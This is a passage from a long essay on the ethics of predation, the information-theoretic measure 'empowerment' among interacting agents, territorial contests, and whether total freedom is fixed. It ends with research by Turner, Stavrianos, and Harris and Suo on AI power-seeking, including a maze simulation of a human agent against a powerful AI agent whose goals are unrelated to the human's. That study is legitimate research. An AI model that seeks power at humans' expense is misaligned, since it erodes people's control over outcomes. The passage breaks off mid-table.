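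McMahan's argument supports siding with the prey only if doing so reduces suffering overall, since a starving wolf suffers too. A reduction is more likely because one wolf eats many animals in its lifetime, but this also raises the problem of how to count one predator against many prey.

### What a predator is owed

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Martha Nussbaum argues that every sentient animal is entitled to a real opportunity to live the kind of life characteristic of its species, up to a reasonable minimum. Her capabilities approach covers what an animal is able to do and be, including life, health, free movement, play and relations with others. These capabilities resemble the options that empowerment counts, but empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight, whereas Nussbaum selects the ones that matter for a particular form of life.

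Predation seems to create a contradiction, because a wolf's form of life includes killing elk and an elk's includes staying alive. Nussbaum doesn't accept that being eaten is part of a prey animal's flourishing. She argues that prey animals live by escaping, and that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger inflicts it as when a person does.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum distinguishes a predator's ability to kill small animals from its ability to exercise its predatory nature and so avoid the pain of frustration. She says that only the second may have value. Her example is a zoo that gives a tiger a large ball on a rope, which lets the tiger use its strength without killing a gazelle.

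This gives a reason for favouring the prey that doesn't depend on strength or number. The predator is owed the use of its abilities but has no claim to a victim. However, the distinction only works if someone feeds the tiger. A wild wolf that kills nothing starves and loses every capability the theory protects. Its need for food, which a ball can't meet, is a stronger claim than its need for exercise.

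Nussbaum doesn't call for people to stop predation across the wild, because they know too little and would probably do great harm. But she objects to admiring it or selling it to tourists as a spectacle. Her case against predation rests on selected opportunities as well as on suffering.

### Fear as a management tool

People who want to restore wolves sometimes hope that frightened elk will leave young trees alone. Oscar Horta opposes such plans in *The Ethics of the Ecology of Fear against the Nonspeciesist Paradigm* (2010) because they impose fear, hunger and violent death on animals to protect vegetation or serve human purposes. Nobody would release predators among people for the sake of plants, so Horta concludes that the plans depend on speciesism, an unjustified disregard for the interests of other species. He thinks people should intervene in nature to reduce the harms that animals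 suffer.

Fear of predators can seriously harm prey, as the sparrow experiment found. *Fear of Predators Suppresses Neurogenesis in the Brains of Wild Songbirds* (2025), an experiment with 12 captive chickadees, found that this fear also reduces the formation of new brain cells. But if Middleton and Kohl are right about Yellowstone, wolves frighten elk too rarely, or at too predictable hours, for fear to harm them much. Fear would then do little to help the willows either, and UC Santa Cruz's review did find inconsistent evidence for cascades driven by fear. The benefits of bringing back wolves would have to come mainly from killing elk, and Horta's objection would mainly concern those deaths.

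If managers kept elk out of a willow grove with a fence instead of wolves, and there was plenty of food elsewhere, the elk would lose options without being frightened or killed. Someone concerned only with suffering would have little to object to, but someone who counts options would have the same objection to the fence as to the wolves, because the grove would be just as closed to the elk. Counting options seems to put too little weight on the difference between a fence and a wolf.

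Anyone who accepts Horta's objection still has to ask how the elk would die without wolves. MacNulty and colleagues suggest that many of the elk that hunters shot in the winter of 1996–97 would otherwise have starved. Elk that starve may suffer longer than elk killed by wolves. Someone could therefore agree with Horta that it is wrong to harm elk for the sake of willows and still accept wolves as the less harmful of two fates for the elk themselves.

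### Predation as part of a wild life

Jennifer Everett argues in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation* (2001) that concern for animals doesn't commit people to protecting every gazelle from every lion. Critics have often used this apparent commitment to make such concern look absurd. Everett replies that caring about wild animals means caring about them as the creatures they are. They flourish by living according to their own natures, and large-scale protection from predators would interfere with that.

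Everett's argument depends on what kind of life is good for a wild animal and has little to do with how many options the animal has. Protecting elk from wolves would usually give each elk more places to go. Everett can reply that a constantly protected elk has lost something that counting places leaves out, such as a life in which its speed and alertness matter.

This argument is more convincing for an adult elk than for a calf that dies in its first weeks. The adult has spent years using the abilities that wolves helped to shape, but the calf has barely begun to live as an elk, and calves make up about half of the wolves' kills. Elk as a kind may flourish under predation even though many individuals do not, but this appeals to the good of the species, while McMahan and Nussbaum are concerned with the individual animal. A related argument for restraint is that wild animals have something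 like sovereignty over their habitat.

A simpler reason not to intervene is that people know too little to predict the results. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that, judging by the human record, large-scale attempts to change ecosystems would do more harm than good. Yellowstone supports his caution, because two groups of experienced ecologists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same willow heights, and nobody knows how many elk the park would have without wolves. But this argument is about the effects of intervening, not about whether predation is bad, and it would weaken as knowledge improved.

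Uncertainty about the effects of predators is a reason to be careful about introducing wolves as well as about removing them. Chris Wilmers, who led the review of 170 studies, supports restoring predators but warns that the results are hard to predict. There is also no neutral policy of leaving nature alone in a place that people already manage so much. People released 66 wolves in Yellowstone and Idaho in the 1990s, and the State of Montana sets the number of elk that hunters may shoot.

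### A predator that doesn't need to hunt

The difference between suffering and options is clearest for a predator that people feed in captivity. Suppose a sanctuary keeps a wolf in an enclosure and feeds it meat from animals that died naturally. The wolf is never hungry, a vet treats its injuries, and it has company and things to do. If it isn't bored or frustrated, someone concerned only with suffering has no reason to want it back in the wild, where it would be cold and hungry and elk would die to feed it.

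The wolf has still lost most of the places it could go. If its enclosure has 16 cells of the kind used in the simulated chases, its empowerment is at most 4 bits over any number of steps. Over twelve steps, an animal on open ground that is sure to survive has 8.29 bits, as in those chases. A wild wolf may die, and if its chance of surviving is the same whichever way it goes, its empowerment is that chance multiplied by 8.29 bits. The wild therefore gives it more options than the enclosure's 4 bits only if its chance of surviving the twelve steps is above about 48%. A concern for options can also favour captivity if the wolf would probably starve in the wild.

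Suppose that the wolf's chance is 90%, which gives it 7.46 bits in the wild. Confinement takes away 3.46 of those bits, but an elk that would otherwise have died keeps 8.29. Someone who adds up the bits would confine the wolf, and so would someone who wants to minimise suffering, but they would disagree about what the wolf has lost. If only suffering matters, the contented wolf has lost nothing, but if options matter, it has lost nearly half of its empowerment and may be owed a larger enclosure or some other compensation.

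Concern for suffering and concern for options lead to opposite conclusions when there is no elk to save. Imagine a wild wolf that kills nothing and lives entirely on carcasses. Moving it into the sanctuary would spare it cold and injury, which is a reason to move it if we care about suffering. But the move would also reduce the wolf's options without increasing any other animal's, which is a reason against it if we care about options.

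Nussbaum's ball on a rope would reduce a captive predator's frustration, and it could also add some bits of empowerment, as the movable box did on the open grid. With enough movable objects, a small enclosure could match a valley in bits. Whether the objects would make up for the loss of the valley depends on what matters in a wolf's life, which a count of distinguishable outcomes doesn't measure.

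## Coupled agents of unequal strength

A wolf and an elk affect each other mainly when they meet, but some agents affect each other all the time. Two people carrying a sofa, for example, each feel every push the other makes. What each can do depends on what the other is doing, so a modeller has to decide how to treat one person's actions before calculating the other's empowerment.

### A bathroom, a well and a mountain

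The Hertfordshire researchers took up this problem soon after they introduced empowerment. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv described empowerment as non-zero-sum, since agents can sometimes gain it together. In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), Capdepuy used two small examples to show how much whether agents can do so depends on the situation.

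In one example, two agents stand outside a bathroom that only one of them can use at a time. While it is empty, each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent inside still has 1 bit, because it can stay or leave, but the agent outside can only wait and has 0 bits. The total is highest if both stay outside. But an agent that maximises only its own empowerment does better to go in, because then the other agent can't take away its bit. If both want to go in, the one with a head start gets the bathroom.

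In the other example, the agents stand beside a well that neither can climb out of without the other's help. An agent in the well has 0 bits of empowerment, so both prefer to stay out, and their interests don't conflict. But if one has already fallen in, an egoistic maximiser at the top has no reason to pull the other out, because its own empowerment is 1 bit either way.

Capdepuy then let two agents act at the same time and looked for Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. All the agents might still do better if they changed together.

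This happened in a contest over a world with two states, where A has most of the control in one state and B has most of it in the other. When A is in control, its choice takes effect 80% of the time if B cooperates and 70% of the time if B interferes. Interfering raises B's chance of taking control from 20% to 30%, so B interferes, and A does the same when B is in control. Because both interfere, each agent has about 0.06 bits at this equilibrium, less than half of the roughly 0.15 bits it could have.

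When both agents preferred the same state, Capdepuy found four equilibria, which gave each agent between 0.16 and 0.50 bits. The best equilibrium reached the maximum possible, but the agents could get stuck at the worst one even though they had the same interests.

In a larger example, two climbers start on a mountain with five levels above the ground. A climber at the top has the most options because it can descend to any level. An attempt to climb one level succeeds 10% of the time without help, but 70% with help from a climber just above. When a computer search improved each climber's strategy for that climber's own benefit, typical results were 0.66 and 1.10 bits each. When the search maximised the sum of their empowerment, most runs reached 1.55 bits each. Capdepuy could not tell whether the selfish climbers did worse because of the search method or because they looked only one step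 ahead. He advised designers to make agents in a competitive environment maximise some combination of their own empowerment and that of others, but did not say how much weight each agent should get.

Distance can also reduce interference. In a 2012 paper, Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line, where they could not share a cell. Each agent could move left, move right or stay. With two empty cells between them, the agents could together put 3.17 bits into their next positions, whether or not they coordinated. Side by side, they could put in 2.5 bits independently and 2.58 with coordination. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that agents might also avoid interfering with each other by tacitly dividing up the things they control, with each keeping its own toy.

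### Other agents as noise

Pendulums and vehicles move continuously, so modellers can't list their possible outcomes the way they could on a grid. Shah and colleagues calculate empowerment for such agents by treating the other agents' actions as noise. They borrow the interference channel from telecommunications, where each sender has its own receiver but also disturbs the others' signals. Here, each agent is a sender and its own sensor is the receiver, whereas in Capdepuy's model both agents read the same state of the world.

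The calculation first predicts how the whole system would move if no agent did anything. It then works out how much a small push by each agent, at each moment, would change every agent's state at the end of the horizon. It assumes these effects are linear, so a push twice as hard has twice the effect.

Next comes the noise for each agent. An agent's own pushes produce some variance in its sensor reading, which is a measure of how widely the reading can range. The sensor has some noise of its own, and the other agents' pushes add more. If the sensor registers a single number, the agent's empowerment is

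$$\text{Empowerment} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{V_{\text{own}}}{V_{\text{sensor}} + V_{\text{others}}}\right)$$

where each V is the variance from that source. Suppose that A and B can each produce a variance of 15 in their own sensors, and that the sensor noise is 1. If nothing connects them, each has 2 bits. If a connection lets each add 4 to the other's noise, each has 1 bit.

Suppose B becomes twice as strong, which multiplies every variance it produces by four. B's empowerment rises to 1.85 bits and A's falls to 0.46, so the total rises from 2 bits to 2.31. If A also becomes twice as strong, each has 1.09 bits and the total drops to 2.18. Someone who wanted the highest total would therefore give the extra strength to only one of them, but there is no reason to choose B over A because they were identical at the start.

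Each agent has to decide how to distribute a limited amount of variance among its pushes. The best plan puts the most effort where a push has a large effect and there is little noise. Engineers call the method for finding this plan water-filling, because effort settles in the quietest places as water settles in the lowest. But each agent's plan changes the noise for the others, so the agents take turns recalculating their best plans, each while the others keep theirs fixed, until no plan changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own plan.

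In the experiments that Shah and colleagues report, this process has little effect. Each agent senses only its own angle, and it influences that angle most by putting its whole budget into the pattern of pushes that moves the angle furthest. Noise from the other agents reduces its empowerment but doesn't change its best plan.

These plans are also hypothetical, since they are used to measure what an agent could do. When an agent moves, it picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next moment, assuming that all the others do nothing. The Nash equilibrium therefore applies to the measurement and not to the agents' behaviour, and a winning agent may not have found the best reply to what its rival is doing.

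### Two pendulums and a tendon

In the first experiment, two pendulums each had a motor at the hinge, and an elastic tendon joined their tips. The agents looked 1.3 seconds ahead. Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque, or turning force, of each motor and recorded which pendulums ended up within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright.

An upright pendulum has high empowerment because it is unstable. A slight push can make it fall to either side, so a small torque has a large effect on its later angle. When the pendulum hangs down, gravity works against the push.

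When both agents were egoistic maximisers and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could rise together. No agent with less than about 0.5 units of torque rose in any run.

Two pendulums that rose together both had high empowerment, but each generally had less than a pendulum that dominated alone, probably because each disturbs the other through the tendon. A strong egoistic maximiser can therefore gain by keeping its neighbour down, even though both can rise. However, the pair's combined empowerment can be higher when both rise than when one dominates.

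The researchers then had the right-hand agent altruistically maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent remained egoistic. The left pendulum now stood upright over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it couldn't have risen if both agents had been egoistic. The stronger the right-hand motor was, the weaker the left-hand motor could be and still bring its pendulum to the top. Shah and colleagues distinguish this attempt to increase another agent's control over itself from earlier work that rewarded agents for influencing what others do, whether or not the others benefit.

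A stronger motor on the right thus helps keep the left pendulum down in one experiment and helps raise it in the other. The stronger pendulum wins under egoistic maximisation, as the stronger animal does in many contests, while under altruistic maximisation the winner is whichever pendulum the designer chose to benefit. Neither strength nor the designer's choice is a good reason for a pendulum to win, since the two differ only in their motors and instructions.

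The egoistic agents don't consider their total empowerment, so the stronger one would hold its neighbour down even if that reduced the total. Its ability to make more use of the upright position would be a reason to favour it only if the aim were to maximise the total and the total were higher with the stronger pendulum up.

### A flock with and without a leader

The other experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents using the Vicsek model, a standard physics model in which every agent moves at the same speed and turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent steer, and each agent's sensor registered only its own heading.

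Without steering, the flock soon moved in one direction and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily. An agent in an aligned flock has little control over its heading because its neighbours keep turning it back towards theirs. When every agent steered to maximise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher. The flock then split into two streams that moved in opposite directions and together formed a single band across the simulated space.

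An agent that heads directly against its neighbours is much like an upright pendulum. If it turns slightly to either side, the neighbours' pull carries it further round, so a little steering has a large effect. This probably explains why agents that want freedom to turn formed two opposing streams instead of scattering.

The agents in this flock were equally strong, so strength could not select a winner, and no single winner emerged. Interference was also local, as the average influence of one agent on another fell about 700-fold from the closest pairs to those in the next band of distance.

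Shah and colleagues then chose one agent in a flock of 100 as leader. All 100 agents, including the leader, maximised the leader's empowerment. The other 99 aligned with one another while the leader moved against them, and the leader's empowerment rose. The researchers describe this as the group giving up its freedom of direction so that the leader can be different.

The experiment shows how much an altruistic group can sacrifice for an agent with no special claim, since any of the 100 could have been the leader. The other 99 agents gave their own empowerment no weight. A group that maximised joint empowerment with equal weights would count their losses, so if each of the 99 lost only 0.1 bits, the leader would have to gain 9.9 bits to keep the total from falling.

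There may be practical reasons to give one agent this much influence. Shah and colleagues compare their results with ants that carry a load together, where a single ant that knows the way can redirect the group. The case for letting that ant lead is stronger than for an agent the experimenters happened to pick, because the ant knows the way and the group needs to get somewhere. The formula for empowerment includes neither that knowledge nor that need.

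### The linear approximation and the sensor

The linear approximation works best for small pushes. Doubling a push often doesn't double its effect, because motors have limits, tendons go slack and animals die. A calculation based on small pushes could miss the difference between a predator that can kill with one bite and one that only disturbs its prey's movements. The pendulum experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that push and pull on each other than about predators and prey.

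The modeller also has to assume a noise level for each sensor. Salge and colleagues explain in their survey that an agent with continuous actions and a perfectly precise sensor could have infinite empowerment, because a single exact number can carry unlimited information. Assuming some noise keeps empowerment finite, but the amount assumed affects comparisons between agents. In the example of A and B, cutting the sensor noise from 1 to 0.25 raises an unconnected agent's empowerment from 2 bits to 2.97, but only from 1 bit to 1.09 for an agent whose neighbour adds 4 to its noise. If a modeller assumed more sensor noise for one of two identical pendulums, that pendulum would appear to have less control over its own movement. The risk of a misleading comparison is greater with animals, because their senses differ between species.

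What agents sense also matters. The agents in the flock sensed only their headings, so the calculation did not count their ability to reach different places or stay near the others. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock, which divided, with one that Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner simulated in 2019. Those agents were also designed to keep their options open, but they saw their neighbours through a simple eye and tried to keep as many different future views available as possible. They stayed together, moved in the same direction and avoided collisions. The two studies used different methods of calculation, so the sensor may not explain the whole difference.

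With some sensors, an agent has empowerment only when others are nearby. In one of their 2007 experiments, Capdepuy and colleagues placed 1,000 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each could sense only how many agents were in the 7-by-7 square around it. An agent far from all others would get the same reading whichever way it moved, and so would have no empowerment. An agent in a dense crowd would also have none, because it couldn't move. As the agents sought the readings with the highest empowerment, they formed clusters, some with a ring of agents around them, which later broke up and gave way to other patterns. If the agents could sense their own positions instead, an agent alone in empty space would have full control over its next reading, and other agents nearby would mostly be obstacles.

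## Territory and the question whether total freedom is fixed

When two animals of the same species want the same territory, the loser usually leaves alive and often unhurt. Strength settles many of these contests, as it did between the joined pendulums, but owners tend to beat intruders, and an intruder may leave without testing the owner's strength. A territory that only one animal can hold is a rivalrous option, but one side's gain equals the other's loss only under narrow conditions. The same is true for people sharing a room.

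### Hawks, doves and owners

Biologists use the hawk-dove game to study when animals fight over something they both want. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove threatens, but retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose a territory adds 4 units to an animal's reproductive success and an injury subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the territory or getting hurt, so each averages (4 − 10)/2, or −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the territory and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, each gets the territory half the time, so each averages 2.

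| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk | −3 | 4 |
| A dove | 0 | 2 |

In a population of doves, a hawk does better than the others, so hawks spread. In a population of hawks, a dove does better because it avoids injury. The mix is stable when both do equally well. If p is the share of hawks, this requires

$$-3p + 4(1-p) = 2(1-p)$$

which gives p = 0.4. With 40% hawks, every animal averages 1.2 units. This is an example of an evolutionarily stable strategy, an idea that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Once nearly all of a population follows such a strategy, no rare alternative can spread.

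The conflict isn't constant-sum, because fights destroy value. A pair that includes a dove gains 4 units in total, the full value of the territory, while two hawks lose 6 between them. With 40% hawks, 16% of meetings are between two hawks, so the average pair gains only 2.4 units.

A convention can recover the rest. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) describe an early and striking result of the theory, that animals might settle a contest without fighting because one role always wins. Under the rule "the owner keeps it", an animal fights if it was there first and retreats if it wasn't. If each animal is the owner half the time, it averages 2 units, and none are injured. No animal gains by breaking the rule. An intruder that fights an owner averages −3 instead of 0, and an owner that only threatens averages 2 instead of 4. A population of doves would also average 2, but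 hawks would invade it.

The opposite convention, "the intruder takes it", also gives an average of 2, and an animal that breaks it loses just as much. Arriving first is therefore no better a reason for winning than arriving second, so the winner of any particular contest is arbitrary. But the animals still have a good reason to follow some rule, because on average they all do better than they would without one.

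The single-contest game leaves out one drawback of the opposite convention, under which intruders win. An owner that has just lost its ground becomes an intruder and could take the ground straight back, so animals might spend their lives changing places. This favours the owners' convention as a rule, though it doesn't show that any particular owner deserves its ground.

The average of 2 also assumes that the animals take turns being owners. An animal that matures after others have taken all the territories is an intruder every time. If it always gives way, it averages 0, which is less than the 1.2 it would get in the mix of hawks and doves. The convention then helps early arrivals at the expense of late ones, which a coin toss would not do.

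No convention of this kind is stable when an animal gains more by winning than it loses by being injured. If the territory were worth 12 units, an intruder would average 1 unit by fighting the owner and 0 by retreating, so it would fight. Leimar and McNamara conclude that animals fight dangerously when losing would leave them few other chances to reproduce. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

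### The speckled wood butterfly

In 1978 the zoologist Nick Davies reported an experiment that seemed to show the owners' convention at work. Male speckled woods, a common European butterfly, perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and pursue females that fly past. Davies netted an owner, waited for another male to arrive in the sunspot, and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time, after a brief interaction. The same male could therefore win or lose depending on which male held the sunspot at the time.

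Later research did not confirm this. Leimar and McNamara report that in field observations, an owner that left for a while usually won its sunspot back from a male that had moved in. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near the territory persisted longer and so were more likely to win.

Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund also challenged the idea that a convention decides these contests. They attribute the results to differences in the males' behaviour, and found that age and body form matter little. Persistent males would become owners by winning, and keep winning because they persist. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) gives this some support, since winners and losers already behaved differently before they met. But the study also found that small artificial ornaments could affect the result, and that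 males became bolder after a defeat, so a male's boldness isn't entirely fixed.

Kemp and Wiklund explain who wins without relying on a convention, but their explanation doesn't give the winner a better claim, since persistence is a kind of strength. The case is slightly different when a male persists because he has met females in that place, since he has reason to expect more from the sunspot than his rival does.

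Owners may also be able to use their ground better. In *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* (2012), a study of an Australian lizard, small residents were more likely to win than larger intruders. The contests often escalated to wrestling, so the lizards weren't just following a convention. The study suggests that residents may know the territory better or see more to lose. An animal that knows where the hiding places are can do more on the same ground, which might count in its favour. But it knows them because it got there first, so the order of arrival still matters indirectly. Leimar and McNamara think that owners in general win mainly because they fight better or value the place more.

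Whether the butterflies' contest is constant-sum also depends on what one counts. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let females choose between a male that owned a sunspot and one that didn't. Owners got about twice as many matings, mainly because most matings began when a male discovered a female flying through the sunspot. Out of three matings, the owner gets about two and the other male one. If the males change places, the total is still three, so the contest is constant-sum when measured in matings.

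The butterflies' contest isn't constant-sum in time or energy, since both males spend some of each on it. But they don't seem to injure each other. The review *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* describes the males flying around each other and then chasing in a straight line, without apparent physical attack, until one leaves. The penalty of 10 for injury in the hawk-dove example therefore has no obvious counterpart here, which is another reason to be cautious about using the butterflies as evidence for that model.

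In *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis) and its effect in territorial contest resolution* (2016), Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues watched 20 territories in a Mexican fir forest and found that owners sometimes let intruders use their flowers. When an owner has more flowers than it can use, an intruder can feed without reducing what the owner eats.

### Steiner's fixed total

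Philosophers have had a similar argument about people and property. Hillel Steiner holds that the total amount of freedom in a society can't change as long as its space and material objects stay the same. Every action needs physical things, including at least a place to perform it. In Steiner's view, a person is free to act if she controls those things, or would control them if she chose to act. Two people can't both control the same thing at the same time, so whatever control one person gains, another must lose. Laws can therefore only move freedom from one person to another.

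On this view, even censorship doesn't reduce total freedom, since the censor gains the freedom that the public loses. In a note to *How Free* (1983), Steiner refers to Karl Marx's remark that press freedom still exists under censorship, because the censor has it.

If Steiner is right that total freedom is fixed, trying to maximise it makes no sense, and only its distribution matters. A rule that adds up everyone's freedom would then give no grounds for favouring one claimant over another, as with the door in the building.

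The abolition of slavery is a hard test for the claim that total freedom is fixed. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that abolition in the United States freed about 12% of the population, and would have raised total freedom if it had left everyone else's freedom unchanged. But slaveholders lost their legal power over other people's labour, and on Steiner's account the gains and losses cancel out. Many people will find that hard to believe, but abolition would be justified even if total freedom stayed the same, because it matters a great deal whether people control their own bodies or someone else does.

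The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed that property restricts freedom as well as protecting it. *Libertarians for State Intervention!* (2005) quotes his example of a public right of way. The right of way restricts the landowner, who can no longer keep walkers out, but without it the government restricts the walkers by keeping them off the land. Cohen concluded that nobody can know in advance how such a transfer affects total freedom. This is weaker than Steiner's claim that total freedom is fixed, since one person's gain need not equal another's loss.

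### Shared tools and a shared room

Cohen also gave an example in 1981 in which a change of rules increases freedom without changing the objects. Two neighbours each own tools that the other lacks. Under ordinary property rules, neither may take the other's tools without permission, even when they are idle. If the neighbours agree that each may borrow any tool the other isn't using, but must return it when the owner needs it, each can do more jobs than before.

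If two neighbours each own four tools and use one at a time, each has four options under the old rule, or 2 bits of empowerment. Under the new rule, each can use any of the eight tools except one that the other neighbour owns and is using. Each therefore has at least seven options, or 2.81 bits, and the total rises from 4 bits to at least 5.61. Owners lose almost nothing because they can call their tools back, though a borrower may have to stop halfway through a job.

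Steiner could reply that an idle saw still gives only one neighbour an option, because if both reached for it, only one would get it. The disagreement is about how to treat what the other person might do. The saw counts as an option for each neighbour if the other is busy with something else, but it counts only once in what they can do together. Calculating empowerment separately for each agent, with the others' behaviour taken as given, counts the saw twice.

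Ian Carter developed the first approach into a general account. In *A measure of freedom* (1999), Carter observes that liberals who want to equalise or maximise freedom assume it is measurable. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, quotes Carter's example of a room with space for ten people. Someone who has the room alone can be in any of ten places. If two people divide it with a wall, each can be in five. If they share it, each can be in any of the nine places the other doesn't occupy. In bits, the total is 4.64 when they divide the room and 6.34 when they share it.

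The table extends the example to more people to show when Steiner's total holds. Its numbers are counts of places. "Dividing" means that each person gets an equal part of the room and must stay in it.

| People in the room | Places open to each, sharing | Total, sharing | Total, dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Dividing the room's ten places among people always gives a total of ten, because each place belongs to one person. Sharing them gives a higher total while any place is empty, because an empty place is open to everyone. When ten people fill the room, nobody can move and the total is ten again. Steiner's claim that total freedom is fixed is therefore true of places when each has a single owner or when a shared space is full.

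Sharing isn't always better. A person who wants to sleep undisturbed or leave papers spread out overnight needs a place that others can't enter, which a shared room may not offer. The male butterfly also needs the sunspot to himself, because he is there to reach females before other males do. Carter's count covers where people can be, but some of what they want to do there requires excluding others.

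Schmidt gives another reason to reject a fixed total of freedom. If one person breaks another's legs, the victim can go to far fewer places and the attacker gains none, so the total falls although no object has changed hands. This argument assumes that being free to do something means being able to do it. Someone could object that a broken leg makes a person unable to walk but not unfree to walk. The objection doesn't apply to empowerment, because empowerment measures ability. Injuries between hawks also lower total empowerment, because the loser loses options that the winner doesn't gain.

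### Ten prisoners and one key

Adding up what each person can do separately can also give too high a total. Schmidt discusses Cohen's 1979 case of ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door then closes for good on the rest. If nobody intends to leave, each of the ten is free to do so because nobody will get in the way, even though at most one of them can ever get out.

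In another room, all ten prisoners can leave. If each prisoner senses only whether he is inside or outside, and the others stay where they are, he has two possible outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment in either room. Total empowerment is 10 bits in both, so it doesn't show the most important difference between the rooms, which is whether all ten can leave.

The two rooms differ in how many outcomes the group can bring about. In the room with one key, either everyone stays or one of the ten leaves, which makes 11 outcomes, or 3.46 bits. In the other room, each prisoner can leave or stay regardless of what the rest do, which makes 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits. The single key imposes the kind of limit that Capdepuy and colleagues found when several agents have to act through the same state of the world.

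Cohen concluded that some freedom belongs to groups and isn't just a sum of individual freedoms. The philosopher Matthew Kramer replied that the difference can be found in each person's freedom by looking at combinations of acts. In the room with one key, no prisoner is free both to leave and to avoid trapping the others. Schmidt accepts this reply, provided that the measure gives such an important combination extra weight. Empowerment gives no outcome extra weight. A wider sensor that registers what happens to the other prisoners doesn't help, because each prisoner still has two outcomes while the others stay put, even though the outcome "leaving" in one room now includes locking nine people in.

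### A theorem about power

In a project under Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, Stavrianos proved a more exact result in game theory about two sides whose interests are completely opposed. The result uses a measure called POWER, which is the reward a player could expect by choosing its best action, averaged over the goals it might have. Like empowerment, POWER reflects the ability to do many things, but it is measured in reward instead of bits and requires specifying the possible goals and their probabilities.

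The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player receives a goal at random. The players know the odds but not each other's goals, and they all act at once. For player i,

$$\text{POWER}_i = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here tᵢ is the player's goal, aᵢ is its action and σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The function f gives the reward that the player can expect from that action, and the symbol E averages over the goals. The theorem assumes that the players' rewards add up to the same number, c, whatever their goals and actions. It then follows that

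$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i \ge c$$

The two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Each player's best action gives it at least as much reward as the way it actually plays. The players' actual rewards add up to c, so the rewards from their best actions add up to at least c. The excess is the reward that players miss by not choosing their best actions.

Suppose A holds a piece of ground with a north and a south entrance, and B tries to get in. If A guards the entrance that B chooses, A keeps the ground and gets 1 point. Otherwise B gets the point. The rewards always add up to 1.

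| A guards | B tries | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, always | North, always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| North, 75% of the time | Either, equally often | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Either, equally often | Either, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the top row, A wins every time, but B could also win every time by switching to the south entrance, so each has a POWER of 1. In the middle row, B wins half the time but would win 75% of the time by always going south, and this difference of 0.25 is the amount by which the sum of their POWERs exceeds 1. When both choose at random, neither can do better, and the sum is exactly 1. Stavrianos compares the cases where the sum exceeds 1 to chess between two beginners, where a perfect player could easily win from either side.

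The lunge and the dodge in the simulated chase followed the same pattern, except that total empowerment fell to zero, while total POWER falls only to 1. A player facing a random opponent has no control over the result but still has an even chance of winning, which POWER counts and empowerment doesn't.

One reader objected that the theorem restates the obvious, because in a constant-sum game, better play by one side leaves less for the other. Turner replied that he had at first wrongly expected the sum of POWER to be constant however the players played, and that he valued having a proof of something people had only taken for granted. The objector then understood that POWER measures how well a player could do if the others kept to their strategies, rather than whether it will win, and became somewhat more interested.

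Another reader objected to the result that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, since bad play doesn't make the players better off as a group. They suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that this would make the total look constant when it isn't. The reader's objection is serious for anyone who wants to maximise a total, because a helper that maximised total POWER would score higher if A and B were predictable.

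Stavrianos calls the general tendency power-scarcity and expects it to grow as agents become better at taking opportunities. At the other extreme, when all players want the same thing, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that total POWER is at its maximum. The players must also coordinate to reach it. If two friends want to use the same entrance but each picks one at random, each has a POWER of 0.5 instead of 1.

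The theorem assumes a constant-sum game, so it can't show that a conflict over territory is one. The hawk-dove game isn't constant-sum, because the pair's total is 4 units after most meetings and −6 after a fight. The theorem applies to contests in which players can lose territory but nothing else, and even then their POWER adds up to the territory's value only if both play as well as they can.

### Two agents that can't share a cell

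Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used a similar measure, POWER, to study two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a simulated maze of 31 cells. The researchers drew each agent's rewards separately at random, so that the two agents' goals were unrelated. They trained the human agent first, then froze its behaviour and trained the AI agent against it, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than a person. They calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured how the two correlated. A correlation of −1 would mean that any gain in one agent's POWER between positions came with a proportional loss in the other's, as would happen if their total POWER were constant.

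At first the agents could occupy the same cell and pass through each other. Harris and Suo then forbade this, so that one agent could block the other's way.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
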